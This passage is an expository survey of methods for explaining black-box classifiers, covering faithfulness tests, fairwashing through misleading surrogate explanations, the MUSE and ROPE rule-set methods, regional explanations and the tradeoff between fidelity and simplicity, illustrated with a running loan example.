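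Faithfulness is hard to test because two tests can disagree about the same explanation. For example, suppose a model rejects anyone with savings under 10 or debt of 15 or more, and an applicant meets both conditions, but the explanation names only debt. One common test keeps the named feature and replaces the rest with values that would not cause a rejection. The model still rejects the applicant, so the explanation passes. Another test replaces the named feature and keeps the rest. The model still rejects the applicant because of savings, so the explanation fails.

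Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, a requirement that an explanation be faithful is incomplete until it specifies what the explanation claims. For this applicant, for example, it is true that the debt was enough for a refusal, but false that the model would have approved the application without it.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) defines faithfulness for decision sets, in which a case is refused if it satisfies at least one rule. An explanation is faithful if it contains every condition of at least one of the model's own rules that the case satisfies. For example, if the model has the rule "income under $5,000", then "income under $5,000 and age 20 or under" is a faithful explanation for a 19-year-old applicant with that income. The explanation doesn't have to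 mention other rules that the applicant also satisfies, such as one about unemployment.

Zhong and colleagues allow the extra condition about age even though the model's rule ignores age. They argue that the owner could split the rule into one for people of 20 or under and one for everyone else without changing any decision, and the first would then be a real rule of the model. They want this freedom because their goal is to help companies explain decisions while revealing as little of the model as possible. However, applicants may wrongly conclude that they would have a better chance at 21.

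This definition guarantees that everyone who meets the stated conditions is refused. But checking it requires access to the model's rules. With a true black box, someone outside the company can only compare outputs, which leaves room for a serious problem.

### Correlated features

Suppose the applicants with low savings are exactly those with high debt. If the black box refuses people for low savings, a surrogate that refuses people for high debt will match every decision. Its fidelity will be 100 percent even though its explanation of the refusals is wrong.

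Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, use the same idea to prove that an explanation can match the black box perfectly and still mislead. In their proof, two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, are always equal. People consider *x₁* a proper basis for the decision and *x₂* an improper one. The black box outputs 1 when *x₂* is at least 0, while the explanation outputs 1 when *x₁* is at least 0. Their outputs are always the same, but the explanation makes a model that relies on an improper feature appear to rely on a proper one.

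Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so a second theorem covers approximate cases. It assumes that users trust a model if its explanation uses the features they want, omits those they object to, and disagrees with the black box in at most a share *t* of cases. A misleading explanation of this kind exists whenever

*d* + 2*r* + *a* ≤ *t*

Here *d* is the disagreement between the black box and its best explanation of any kind, and *r* is the disagreement between the black box and the best acceptable model, which leaves out the objectionable features. The fidelity lost by requiring an explanation of that acceptable model to be acceptable too is *a*. With *d* and *r* at 2 percent and *a* at 1 percent, the total is 7 percent, so a user who accepts 90 percent fidelity can be misled. The important term is *r*, which is small when the remaining features together reveal the missing one,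 as zip code can reveal race.

Correlation also makes the features in explanations made in good faith less certain. In another of Burger's experiments, changing how LIME generated its altered copies changed the most important feature in 16 to 20 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when the same method was run again. The explanations' agreement with the black box hardly changed. The established tests of whether explanations reflect a model's behavior often need a known right answer or artificial data, as *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes, but a bank or court has neither for its own black box.

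### Law students and a misleading explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations would mislead people. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest at least some familiarity. The students reviewed 37 features from the records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail and marked which features a model should and should not use. They clearly favored excluding race and gender, and most often chose to include earlier time in jail and an earlier failure to appear in court.

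The researchers deliberately built a model that went against these wishes. It used race and gender but neither of the two popular features. One of its rules labeled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was 83 percent accurate on test cases. It was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and see what people who knew how it worked thought of it.

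They also modified MUSE so that it could exclude chosen features from every rule and reward the use of others, then used it to make three explanations of the model. One rule in the most misleading explanation labeled a defendant charged with a felony as risky if they had at least one earlier arrest and had once failed to appear in court.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, picked at random. The instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students then said, yes or no, whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and why.

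| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail time and failure to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of feature | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the popular features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, and the students' written reasons were consistent with this. Adding the popular features may have raised trust a little further, but with only about ten students per group, the difference between 70 and 88 percent could easily be chance. The difference between 10 and 70 percent is much less likely to be chance. The students answered one question about deployment and decided no bail cases, so the study is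 evidence about trust in a model, not the quality of decisions.

The warning about correlations did not protect them, and a minimum fidelity of 97 percent would not have either. A company could use the same method to hide discrimination, which Aïvodji and colleagues call fairwashing. They tested how easy this is on four datasets about income, marketing, reoffending and credit default. They fitted surrogates to several kinds of black box while limiting how unequally each surrogate could treat two groups. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the black box still had fidelity above 81 percent on the reoffending data and above 90 percent on the others.

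These surrogates did about as well on new people from the same population. Many also matched other models trained on the same data, so an explanation might still look faithful after the company updated its model. A regulator who checks only fidelity on a fresh sample would therefore miss most cases of fairwashing.

### Tests on shifted data

A better test uses data in which the features are related differently. If the lender opens a branch where many applicants have both high savings and high debt, the surrogate that wrongly uses debt will refuse these applicants, whom the black box will approve.

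In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) built explanations of a neural network on one population and measured their fidelity on another. They used bail records from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. For bail, MUSE's fidelity fell from 75 to 59 percent, LIME's from 79 to 64 percent and SHAP's from 76 to 66 percent. Such a drop suggests that the explanation depends on patterns in the first population. But if savings and debt are correlated in both populations, the test won't detect an explanation that names one when the model uses the other.

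### Explanations built to survive shifts

The same researchers proposed a method called ROPE, which prepares for shifts in advance. Ordinary distillation minimizes the average disagreement on the cases in the data. ROPE looks at small changes *δ* to each case and counts only the one that causes the worst disagreement:

minimize over *E*: average over cases of [ max over *δ* of ℓ(*E*(*x* + *δ*), *B*(*x* + *δ*)) ]

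Here ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The perturbations can change only a few features, each by a limited amount. A surrogate that uses debt in place of savings is now penalized, because changing savings alone can change the black box's output but not the surrogate's.

For numerical outputs, if the average worst-case error is at most ε, then changing any one feature within the limit changes the two outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. This guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and it doesn't cover larger changes.

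The fidelity of a single ROPE rule set on the bail data fell only from 64 to 61 percent, but it started well below MUSE's 75 percent. Dividing the defendants into clusters and fitting a rule set to each raised ROPE's figures to 82 and 77 percent. In another test, the black box was itself a readable rule set, so the explanations could be compared with its actual rules. ROPE's clustered explanations shared an average of 6.3 rules with it, compared with 4.4 for MUSE. This is direct evidence that ROPE recovers more of a model's real rules than MUSE does, though not all of them.

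### Access for users and auditors

Letting people ask their own questions can also uncover a misleading explanation. The six law students who did not take part in the main study explored the same bail model with MUSE, which can give separate rules for each race or gender on request. Only one trusted the model. The sample is very small, but the result is close to the 9.1 percent of students who trusted the model after seeing its real rules.

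An auditor can use what-if queries to check whether a model uses a particular feature. If changing only a defendant's race changes the output, the model uses race, even if its explanation doesn't include race. This works even when race is perfectly correlated with other features in the real data, because the auditor can enter combinations that never occur there.

However, the owner controls the answers and could give fairer ones during an audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) cites work by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showing that an auditor can detect such manipulation by comparing the answers with a private set of labeled cases. Even when the answers are honest, if a lender removes race from its model but keeps zip code, changing race alone will never change the output, and the auditor has to compare refusal rates among real applicants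 instead.

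## Explaining a model region by region

The lender's points score agrees with the black box on only half the applicants aged 60 or over. The score gives no points for age and applies the same rates to everyone, so it can't represent a stricter limit on debt for older people. Subtracting points for age would lower all their totals by the same amount, whatever they owed.

Suppose the lender keeps the score for applicants under 60 and uses a separate rule for the other 80: refuse if debt is 5 or more (in thousands of dollars), and otherwise approve. The counts for this group might be:

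| Applicants aged 60 or over | Black box refuses | Black box approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 5 or more: rule refuses | 57 | 5 | 62 |
| Debt under 5: rule approves | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Disagreements among older applicants fall from 40 to 8. Adding the 80 disagreements among younger applicants gives a total of 88, so overall fidelity rises from 88 to 91.2 percent. That increase is small, but fidelity for older applicants rises from 50 to 90 percent. The explanation predicts refusal for 62 of the 80 older applicants, close to the black box's 60 refusals, whereas the score alone predicted 20. An auditor who reads the explanation will now see that the lender turns away most older applicants.

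Here the lender already knew where the score failed. With dozens of features, there are too many possible regions to check by hand, so a program has to find the ones where the score fails.

### Two-level decision sets

MUSE, the framework that Lakkaraju and colleagues presented in 2019, searches for regions and rules at the same time. Its explanations are two-level decision sets, the format that the same researchers had used for BETA. Each rule is a triple (*q*, *s*, *c*), where *q* is the outer condition that describes the subspace, *s* is the inner condition and *c* is the label. Both *q* and *s* can join several requirements with "and". The lender's new region needs two triples:

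- (age 60 or over, debt 5 or more, refuse)
- (age 60 or over, debt under 5, approve)

Joining *q* and *s* turns each triple into an ordinary rule, so an ordinary decision set can express anything a two-level set can. With two levels, though, a loan officer can find the applicant's region first and skip the rules for the other regions.

To compare possible explanations, MUSE counts several things on a set of cases that the black box has already labeled. For the two triples above, the counts are:

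| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Cases where a rule applies but the black box gives another label | 8 |
| Rule overlap | Cases where two rules both apply, added up over all pairs of rules | 0 |
| Coverage | Cases where at least one rule applies | 80 |
| Size | Triples | 2 |
| Conditions | All requirements, with the outer ones counted again for each triple | 4 |
| Shared features | Features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition | 0 |

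Disagreement in this sense counts a case twice if two rules get it wrong and not at all if no rule covers it, so it is not quite the opposite of fidelity. An explanation with no rules would have a disagreement of zero, which is why MUSE also has to reward coverage.

The objective is the same as BETA's. If we leave out the constants, which don't affect which explanation is best, MUSE looks for the rules with the lowest value of

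λ₁(conditions) + λ₂(shared features) + λ₃(rule overlap) − λ₄(coverage) + λ₅(disagreement)

In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues also limited each explanation to 20 rules, 5 subspaces, and 7 requirements in any one condition. A single rule could therefore have up to 14 requirements, seven at each level.

With all the weights set to 1, adding the refusal rule for older applicants changes the total by 2 − 62 + 5 = −55, and adding the approval rule changes it by 2 − 18 + 3 = −13. Both are improvements. If the lender cares more about brevity and sets λ₁ to 10, the approval rule changes the total by 20 − 18 + 3 = +5, so the program leaves it out and those 18 applicants get the default label.

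Few users would know what weights to choose. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5 percent of the data to tune them, starting every weight at 100 and lowering them one at a time. They stopped when the rules covered less than 95 percent of cases, when more than 5 percent of cases fell under several rules, or when agreement with the black box fell to 85 percent or less.

### Where the candidate conditions come from

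MUSE takes its conditions from a list that a standard algorithm, Apriori, prepares before the search. Apriori keeps the single requirements that hold for at least 1 percent of cases, then tries pairs of those, then groups of three, and so on. A combination can't be more common than any of its parts, so Apriori can skip every combination that contains a rare part. If the list has 100 combinations for each of the two levels, and there are two labels, there are 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 candidate rules.

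The 1 percent threshold keeps the list short, but it can remove small groups. For the lender, 1 percent is 10 applicants, so "age 60 or over", which holds for 80, stays on the list. A condition that holds for only eight people is removed before the search begins, however differently the black box treats them. In the bail records that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, the threshold is about 860 defendants. A rule can still cover a smaller group by combining an outer and an inner condition that are each common but rarely occur together, but no single condition on the list can describe that group.

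Fidelity barely reflects this problem, because getting all eight applicants wrong lowers the lender's score by only 0.8 points. A lower threshold would include such groups again, but it would also add many more candidates to search and produce rules based on very few people. An auditor concerned about a particular small group should probably measure fidelity for that group separately instead of relying on the program to find it.

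### Letting the user choose the regions

A doctor may want to know how a depression model treats smokers and people who exercise. MUSE lets the doctor name those two features, then removes every condition that uses any other feature from the outer list. The inner conditions can still use any feature, although the penalty on shared features makes them less likely to repeat smoking or exercise. Lakkaraju and Bastani modified this framework to build their misleading bail explanations, so control over the features can also help someone hide what a model does.

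Customization can make an explanation worse. It only removes candidates, so the best customized explanation can never score better on the objective than the best unrestricted one. If smoking hardly affects the model's predictions, a doctor who asks for regions based on smoking may get longer rules or lower fidelity.

Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated such requests by picking features at random 100 times. For comparison, they divided the cases by every combination of the chosen features' values and ran two other rule learners separately in each part, one producing decision sets and the other decision lists. At the same fidelity, MUSE used 22 percent fewer rules than the decision sets and 38 percent fewer than the decision lists. This suggests that choosing the regions and the rules together helps even when the user has already chosen the features.

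### Local search and the one-fifth guarantee

MUSE uses the same local search as BETA, deleting or exchanging rules as long as the total improves. An exchange adds one rule and removes up to three. When no step improves the total by more than a tiny factor, MUSE sets the chosen rules aside and searches again among the remaining candidates. After four rounds, it keeps the best result.

This procedure comes from a 2009 paper by Jon Lee and three coauthors. For a problem with *k* constraints of a certain type, it guarantees at least

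1 / (*k* + 2 + 1/*k* + δ)

of the best possible total, where δ is a small number that the user picks. MUSE has three caps, so *k* = 3 and the fraction is about 0.19, or roughly a fifth.

The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that adding a rule to an explanation never helps more than adding it to a subset of that explanation. It also requires each cap to be a matroid. A matroid allows the empty set and every subset of an allowed set. If one allowed set is smaller than another, at least one new element from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the cap.

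The cap of 20 rules meets this requirement because an explanation with 5 rules can always be extended with a rule from an explanation with 8. The cap of seven requirements also meets it, because it only excludes some candidate rules from the start. In the appendix to their paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues work through the cap on rules and state that the other two behave the same way.

The cap on subspaces doesn't guarantee that a smaller allowed explanation can take a rule from a larger one and still be allowed. With a cap of one subspace, an explanation with one rule for applicants under 40 is allowed, and so is one with two rules for applicants of 60 or over. But adding either of those two rules to the smaller explanation would give it two subspaces. The actual cap of five has the same problem, since an explanation with one rule in each of five subspaces can't take any of six rules that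 all belong to a sixth.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to MUSE as published. One repair is to fix up to five regions in advance and count shared features against all of them. The cap on the number of regions then holds automatically, and a guarantee of the same kind covers the choice of rules inside them. That guarantee doesn't cover the choice of regions, which is the main point of MUSE. A program could repeat the search for every choice of regions, but with 100 candidate outer conditions there are about 75 million ways to choose five.

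The one-fifth claim will usually be true anyway, because of the large constants described earlier for BETA. With 1,000 applicants and 100 candidate conditions at each level, the constant for rule overlap alone is 100 billion, while coverage can add at most 1,000 to the score. At equal weights, even an explanation with no rules would meet the one-fifth threshold. The case for MUSE therefore depends on how well its explanations did in experiments.

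### Fidelity on bail, school and depression records

Lakkaraju and colleagues used three datasets. The first covered about 86,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail or kept in jail, the second about 21,000 high school students who graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out, and the third about 33,000 people with or without a diagnosis of depression. The black-box models included neural networks, boosted trees and random forests.

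The researchers compared MUSE with ordinary decision sets, decision lists, and a version of LIME that gives rules instead of weights. The main result, for the neural network trained on the depression data, was similar to BETA's. MUSE averaged 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods averaged at least 20. Fidelity at that length was about 80 percent, slightly below the 85 percent reported for BETA. When they counted rules instead of conditions, ordinary decision sets did about as well as MUSE, so MUSE's advantage was that its rules were shorter. Results for the other datasets and black boxes were similar.

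An explanation with the maximum of 20 such rules would contain 200 conditions. This somewhat overstates how much of a MUSE explanation a reader has to read, because it counts the outer conditions again for every rule in the same subspace. But at 80 percent fidelity, the rules also disagree with the model on one patient in five. A doctor could use them to get a general idea of the model, but shouldn't rely on them to work out its prediction for a particular patient.

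### Whether people could read the rules

The main user study in the MUSE paper has the same number of participants (33) and the same results as BETA's, so the two are best treated as one study. Each person saw one kind of explanation and answered five questions. A typical question described a 65-year-old woman and asked whether one could be certain from the explanation that the model would label her "healthy" and, if not, what else would have to be true. In a separate study, another 11 people answered the same questions with customized explanations.

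| Explanation | Right answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, customized | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The samples are small. If the 33 people were evenly divided, each group gave 55 answers, of which about 52, 49 and 46 were right. A difference of three right answers could easily be chance. The differences in time are larger and more convincing, especially between MUSE and the decision list.

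Customization halved the time, but the setup was favorable because the researchers always showed an explanation whose regions used the features in the question. For example, a question about a patient who smoked and didn't exercise came with regions based on smoking and exercise. In practice, a doctor would first have to work out which features to ask for.

As noted for BETA, these questions tested whether people could read the rules, not whether they could predict the model.

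Lakkaraju and colleagues planned the same test with LIME but dropped it because LIME doesn't specify where each of its local models applies and people found the questions almost impossible to answer. All 12 people they asked preferred to use MUSE's explanation for such questions.

### Anchors, and regions that also exclude

The anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues are also regions, but each search starts from one case and only has to find a rule that is precise enough. The earlier rule "If savings are under 10 and debt is 15 or more, refuse" applies to 200 of the lender's applicants, including the 32-year-old, and the black box refuses 190 of them, or 95 percent. If it also refuses 95 percent of the altered cases the rule covers, the rule can serve as an anchor for that applicant. But the black box refuses another 110 people, and each of them would need an anchor from a separate search. The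 definition of an anchor doesn't limit how many there are in total or how much they overlap.

A precise rule also leaves open what happens outside its region. An applicant who reads the anchor may assume that paying off some debt would bring approval, but the black box might still refuse for another reason. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for regions where the prediction nearly always holds inside and nearly always fails outside. They multiply two shares:

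(share of cases inside the region with the output) × (share of cases outside it without the output)

The black box refuses 95 percent of the applicants the lender's rule covers and approves 690 of the other 800, or 86 percent, so the product of the two rates is 0.82. A narrower rule that covers 20 applicants, of whom the black box refuses 19, would have the same precision. But the black box approves only 71 percent of the applicants outside that rule, so the product is 0.68. This measure therefore favors a rule that accounts for most of the refusals.

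On data about serious payment problems, Chen and colleagues' regions scored 0.98 on this product, compared with 0.88 for the best of 17 other methods and 0.56 for decision sets. On a German credit dataset, they scored 0.75 and the best other method scored 0.72, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the other methods were not designed to maximize this product, and the comparison did not include MUSE.

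The improvement makes the regions harder to read. Each region has a curved boundary, defined by a formula with squares and products of the features. With only four features, the formula can have 15 numbers. The method also has to calculate how tiny changes in the input alter the model's output, so it doesn't suit boosted trees or a model that the user can only query. A data scientist could use such a region to study a model, but a loan officer could hardly apply it in daily work.

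### Grouping cases with similar local explanations

Regions can also come from local explanations. LIME gives every applicant a list of weights, and if hundreds of applicants have nearly the same list, one list could be used for all of them.

Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) developed *SUBPLEX*, a visual tool of this kind, during a year of work with a retail finance company. It groups similar lists of weights and plots them, and users can merge or split the groups. The company's experts wanted to know, among other things, whether their credit model used different features for different groups of customers. Most of them had built the model themselves, so they could investigate an unclear group with their own code.

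A loan officer would find such groups harder to use. Two applicants may have the same weights for debt and savings but differ greatly in age and income, so the group may have no simple description. The officer then has no written condition for deciding which explanation applies to a new applicant. *Regional Explanations* (2026), which also groups cases by feature importance, acknowledges that members of a group need not have similar feature values.

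The choice of how many groups to make is also difficult. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, avoid fixing the number in advance by building a tree of explanations. They look for weights for all cases together that minimize

(errors near each case) + α(size of the weights) + β(differences between the weights of different cases)

The term with α limits each explanation to a few features. At β = 0, every case has its own LIME explanation. As β rises, similar explanations merge into larger groups, until one explanation covers every case. The errors stay in the formula throughout, so the program keeps checking the merged explanations against the black box. A simpler method merges finished LIME explanations without this check. The full method had 8 percent less error than the simpler one for neural networks, but only 2 percent less for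 random forests.

The study of the multilevel method also tested whether people could predict the model's output from its explanation, which the MUSE study did not. Thirty data scientists playing the role of loan officers saw explanations of four groups of borrowers, then guessed the repayment probability that a random forest had given to each of 10 applicants. The average squared error was 0.033 with the multilevel method and about 0.11 with each of two alternatives, or typical errors of about 18 and 33 percentage points.

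The participants also picked the group that each applicant resembled most. They were right in 7.5 of 10 cases with the multilevel method, 2.9 with a selection of LIME explanations and 0.7 with the simpler merging method. Guessing at random among four groups would give 2.5, so the merging method's explanation misled people. Only ten people used each method, but these differences are too large to be chance. Every group saw an explanation, so it is unclear how much even the best method helped. Data scientists may also do better at this task than real loan officers.

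### Giving each group a description

Subgroup discovery, an older technique, solves the problem of groups without a description by finding groups that simple conditions describe. *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a neural network that sends reports of software problems to one of 30 support teams. The program starts with all the reports in one group and fits a weighted sum that imitates the network on altered copies of those reports. It then splits a group in two with a condition, such as whether the report contains the word "stock", and fits a new sum to each part. It always makes the split that reduces the error most.

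With 25 groups, the explanations matched the network's first choice of team with an F1 score of 0.87. (F1 combines precision with the share of relevant cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Explaining each of 2,000 reports separately gave 0.88, so nearly all the detail in those local explanations was unnecessary in this application. But the 0.87 is for the full sums, each of which could contain hundreds of words, and the charts that Remil and colleagues present show only the most important ones.

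In *Equi-explanation Maps*, Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) divide the features' ranges into boxes. Their program calculates a local explanation at each corner of a box, and if the explanations differ too much, it cuts the box in half and repeats. It then merges boxes with similar explanations into larger regions. In a map of a heart disease model, cholesterol had a weight of 0.68 for a group of patients aged 29 to 44 with high cholesterol, but only 0.20 for a group aged 63 to 77 with lower cholesterol.

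These maps had a fidelity of 86 to 88 percent on two medical datasets, compared with 49 to 62 percent for explanations built from four typical cases. However, the maps contained about five times as many numbers. The test cases were random points within the features' ranges, so many may describe patients who could not exist. The method also becomes impractical with many features, because a box with 20 features has more than a million corners. And if the model behaves the same way at every corner of a box, the program won't detect different behavior in the middle.

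Chowdhury and colleagues had 10 students use both the maps and MUSE. The students were 8.5 percent more accurate with MUSE at predicting the black box's label for a case, but 46 percent more accurate with the maps at naming the features that mattered most in a region. The right answers for naming features came from LIME, whose weights are much like those in the maps, so that comparison favored the maps. Seven of the 10 students found the maps more informative, but only three found them easier to understand. The study is weak evidence in favor of rules for a loan officer who mainly wants to know whom the model refuses.

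More recent methods turn local explanations into rules. For each predicted label, *CFIRE* (2025) finds combinations of features that the local explanations often mark as important together, then builds a set of rules from them. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), each rule is a box that limits only the features a local explanation picked out. If a new case doesn't fit any box, the program updates the rules. This could suit a lender that keeps receiving new kinds of applicants, whereas a MUSE explanation would give them the default label until someone ran MUSE again. Both newer methods depend on the local explanations identifying the right features, and the earlier experiments showed that LIME's top feature can change between runs.

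### Splitting where effects change

Local explanation methods often disagree with each other about the same model. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use this disagreement to find regions. One of their examples is the model

*f* = 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + 2*x*₄

where *x*₂ is +1 for half of the cases and −1 for the other half. Raising *x*₁ by one raises the output by 3 in half of the cases and lowers it by 3 in the rest. A method that reports the average effect finds that *x*₁ has none, while a method that includes its combination with *x*₂ finds a large one. If we split the cases by *x*₂, both methods agree: the effect is +3 in one region and −3 in the other.

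GRANITE makes such splits automatically, the way an algorithm grows a decision tree. Herbinger and colleagues show that several earlier regional methods are special cases of it. They tested it on models of hourly bike rentals, where the time of day has different effects on working days and days off. One split left 26 to 30 percent of the original disagreement about individual effects, and three levels of splits, which make at most eight regions, left 3 to 4 percent. Splits can also reduce disagreement that comes from correlated features, if the features are less correlated within each region.

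A short explanation of a region is less misleading when a feature has a similar effect on everyone in it, because the average effect is then close to the effect on each person. A lender would still need to check fidelity, which is how often a set of rules matches the black box's decisions, because the similarity of effects doesn't measure it.

Herbinger and colleagues note that the method works best when effects change abruptly. The lender's model is an easy case if its limit on debt drops sharply at age 60. If the limit instead fell a little with every year of age, two regions would describe it badly. The lender would have to use many narrow age bands, each with its own rule, or accept errors near the edges of a few wide ones.

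## What simplicity costs and what it gains

Each age band the lender adds makes its explanation more faithful but longer. To judge whether a shorter explanation is worth the lost fidelity, the lender has to know what people can do with a short explanation that they can't do with a long one, and counting the rules doesn't measure that.

### Complexity, and what people can do

Researchers sometimes use "interpretable" to mean that a model or explanation is small, which anyone can check by counting its rules, conditions or features. At other times they mean that people can predict the model's output, notice its mistakes or correct them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. An experimenter can change the number of features or hide the formula, then measure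 how well people do at particular tasks. The same change may improve performance on one task and reduce it on another.

A model's complexity can be counted in more than one way. In a balanced decision tree with 16 leaves, a loan officer answers 4 questions to look up one applicant but has to read all 15 to know how the tree treats everyone. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations needed to work out one output. The lender's points score takes about six: three multiplications, two additions or subtractions, and a comparison with the pass mark. Their 1,000 participants worked out models' outputs and predicted how small changes to the input would affect them. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, so a simple count is a reasonable guide to complexity for these tasks.

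### Four experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models almost always gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behavior came from the presentation.

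In the first experiment, 1,250 people considered 12 apartments. Those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. However, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula, even though copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

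One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the bathrooms alone contributed $1.05 million and the prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results.

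In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they heard about the model. This time, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The fourth experiment had 800 people, who did not make these first estimates. The disadvantage of seeing the formula came back, but it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The numbers in the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment.

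In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but both experiments gave the same result. The formula was the model itself, so a lack of faithfulness can't explain any of these problems. A long explanation can apparently be worse than none, but the participants were laypeople working with one linear model, and doctors reading a set of rules might behave differently.

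### Fidelity plotted against complexity

A curve of fidelity against complexity shows how much each addition to an explanation gains. Suppose that a program finds these rule sets for the lender's black box:

| Conditions | Fidelity | Gain per added condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (approve everyone) | 70% | |
| 2 (the savings and debt rule) | 88% | 9 points |
| 4 | 92% | 2 points |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 points |
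| 40 | 97% | 0.07 points |

The curve of fidelity against number of conditions rises steeply and then flattens. A loan officer who needs a general idea of the model would probably stop at four conditions, while an auditor with a computer might as well use 40. MUSE's fidelity of about 80 percent at 10 conditions per rule is one point on such a curve.

The flat part of the curve can still matter a great deal to a small group. The separate debt rule for applicants aged 60 or over added little to the explanation's overall fidelity but made it far more accurate for that group. The lender should therefore draw a separate curve for each group it cares about.

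Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines the ideal version of this curve. For a black box *B*, the error at size *k* is

ε(*k*) = the smallest disagreement with *B* that any explanation of size *k* or less can achieve

The lowest error possible for an explanation of size at most *k* never rises as *k* grows, because a higher limit still allows every smaller explanation. Measured error can still rise, because the search may miss the best explanation or the test cases may differ from those used in the search. Rao measures size by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. No general method can calculate this length, so in practice people count rules or conditions.

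The shape of the curve depends on the black box. If a model refuses everyone with a debt of 15 or more and approves everyone else, a surrogate with one condition has perfect fidelity. Suppose instead that the model refuses younger applicants with high debt and older applicants with low debt, and that all four combinations of age and debt are equally common. A surrogate that uses only age, or only debt, agrees with this model half the time, while one that uses both can match it completely. A program that adds one feature at a time would not improve fidelity with its first step and might stop there.

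How simple an accurate explanation can be also depends on the data. If all the applicants at a new branch are young, debt alone explains this model perfectly there. Rao proves that for smooth models in general, the explanation size needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of features. With 10 bands per feature, two features make 100 combinations and five make 100,000. This is a worst case, and many real models do not use most combinations.

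The form of an explanation also affects how simple it can be while remaining accurate. For example, a model might refuse anyone who meets at least two of three conditions. Three rules with two conditions each describe it exactly, but a decision tree has to test all three conditions for some people. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) studies formulas of this type and shows that some have no equally shallow tree.

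### When a shallow tree is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, examine when a shallow tree can imitate a yes-no classifier, whatever the mix of cases. They fix the kind of question that the tree may ask and measure its size by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. For simple kinds of question, such as whether one feature is above a threshold, they prove that exactly one of these statements is true:

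- For some mix of cases, no tree can get arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get as close as anyone likes for every mix of cases, but no limit on their depth, even one that depends on the accuracy, works for all mixes.
- One fixed depth is enough for every mix of cases and every level of accuracy.

Suppose a black box approves everyone whose savings exceed their debt. A tree that uses only age can't imitate it. A tree that compares savings and debt separately with fixed thresholds can approximate the dividing line with a staircase, but it needs more steps as more applicants have nearly equal savings and debt.

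A gap around the dividing line changes this. Suppose all amounts are between $0 and $100,000, and every applicant's savings and debt differ by at least $1,000. Seven questions can place the savings in a band $1,000 wide, and an eighth can determine whether the debt is below that band, so the tree classifies every applicant correctly. Bressan and colleagues make the same points with a disk instead of a diagonal line.

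Surprisingly, there are no cases in between, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the required accuracy rises. But the fixed depth can be enormous. A fixed depth is always enough for the lender's boosted trees if the surrogate may use the same thresholds, because a large enough single tree can copy them exactly.

A related result does give a number. Suppose that for every mix of cases, some tree of depth *d* agrees with the classifier in at least a share ½ + γ of cases. Then the depth needed to reduce disagreement to ε is at most

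(*d* / 2γ²) × ln(1 / 2ε)

If trees of depth 2 always reach 70 percent agreement, this formula guarantees 95 percent agreement at a depth of 58, which is more questions than a loan officer would work through. The proofs also show only that such trees exist, and Bressan and colleagues don't address how to find them efficiently. In the savings and debt example, allowing the question "Are savings greater than debt?" would help far more than adding depth, because that one question settles every case.

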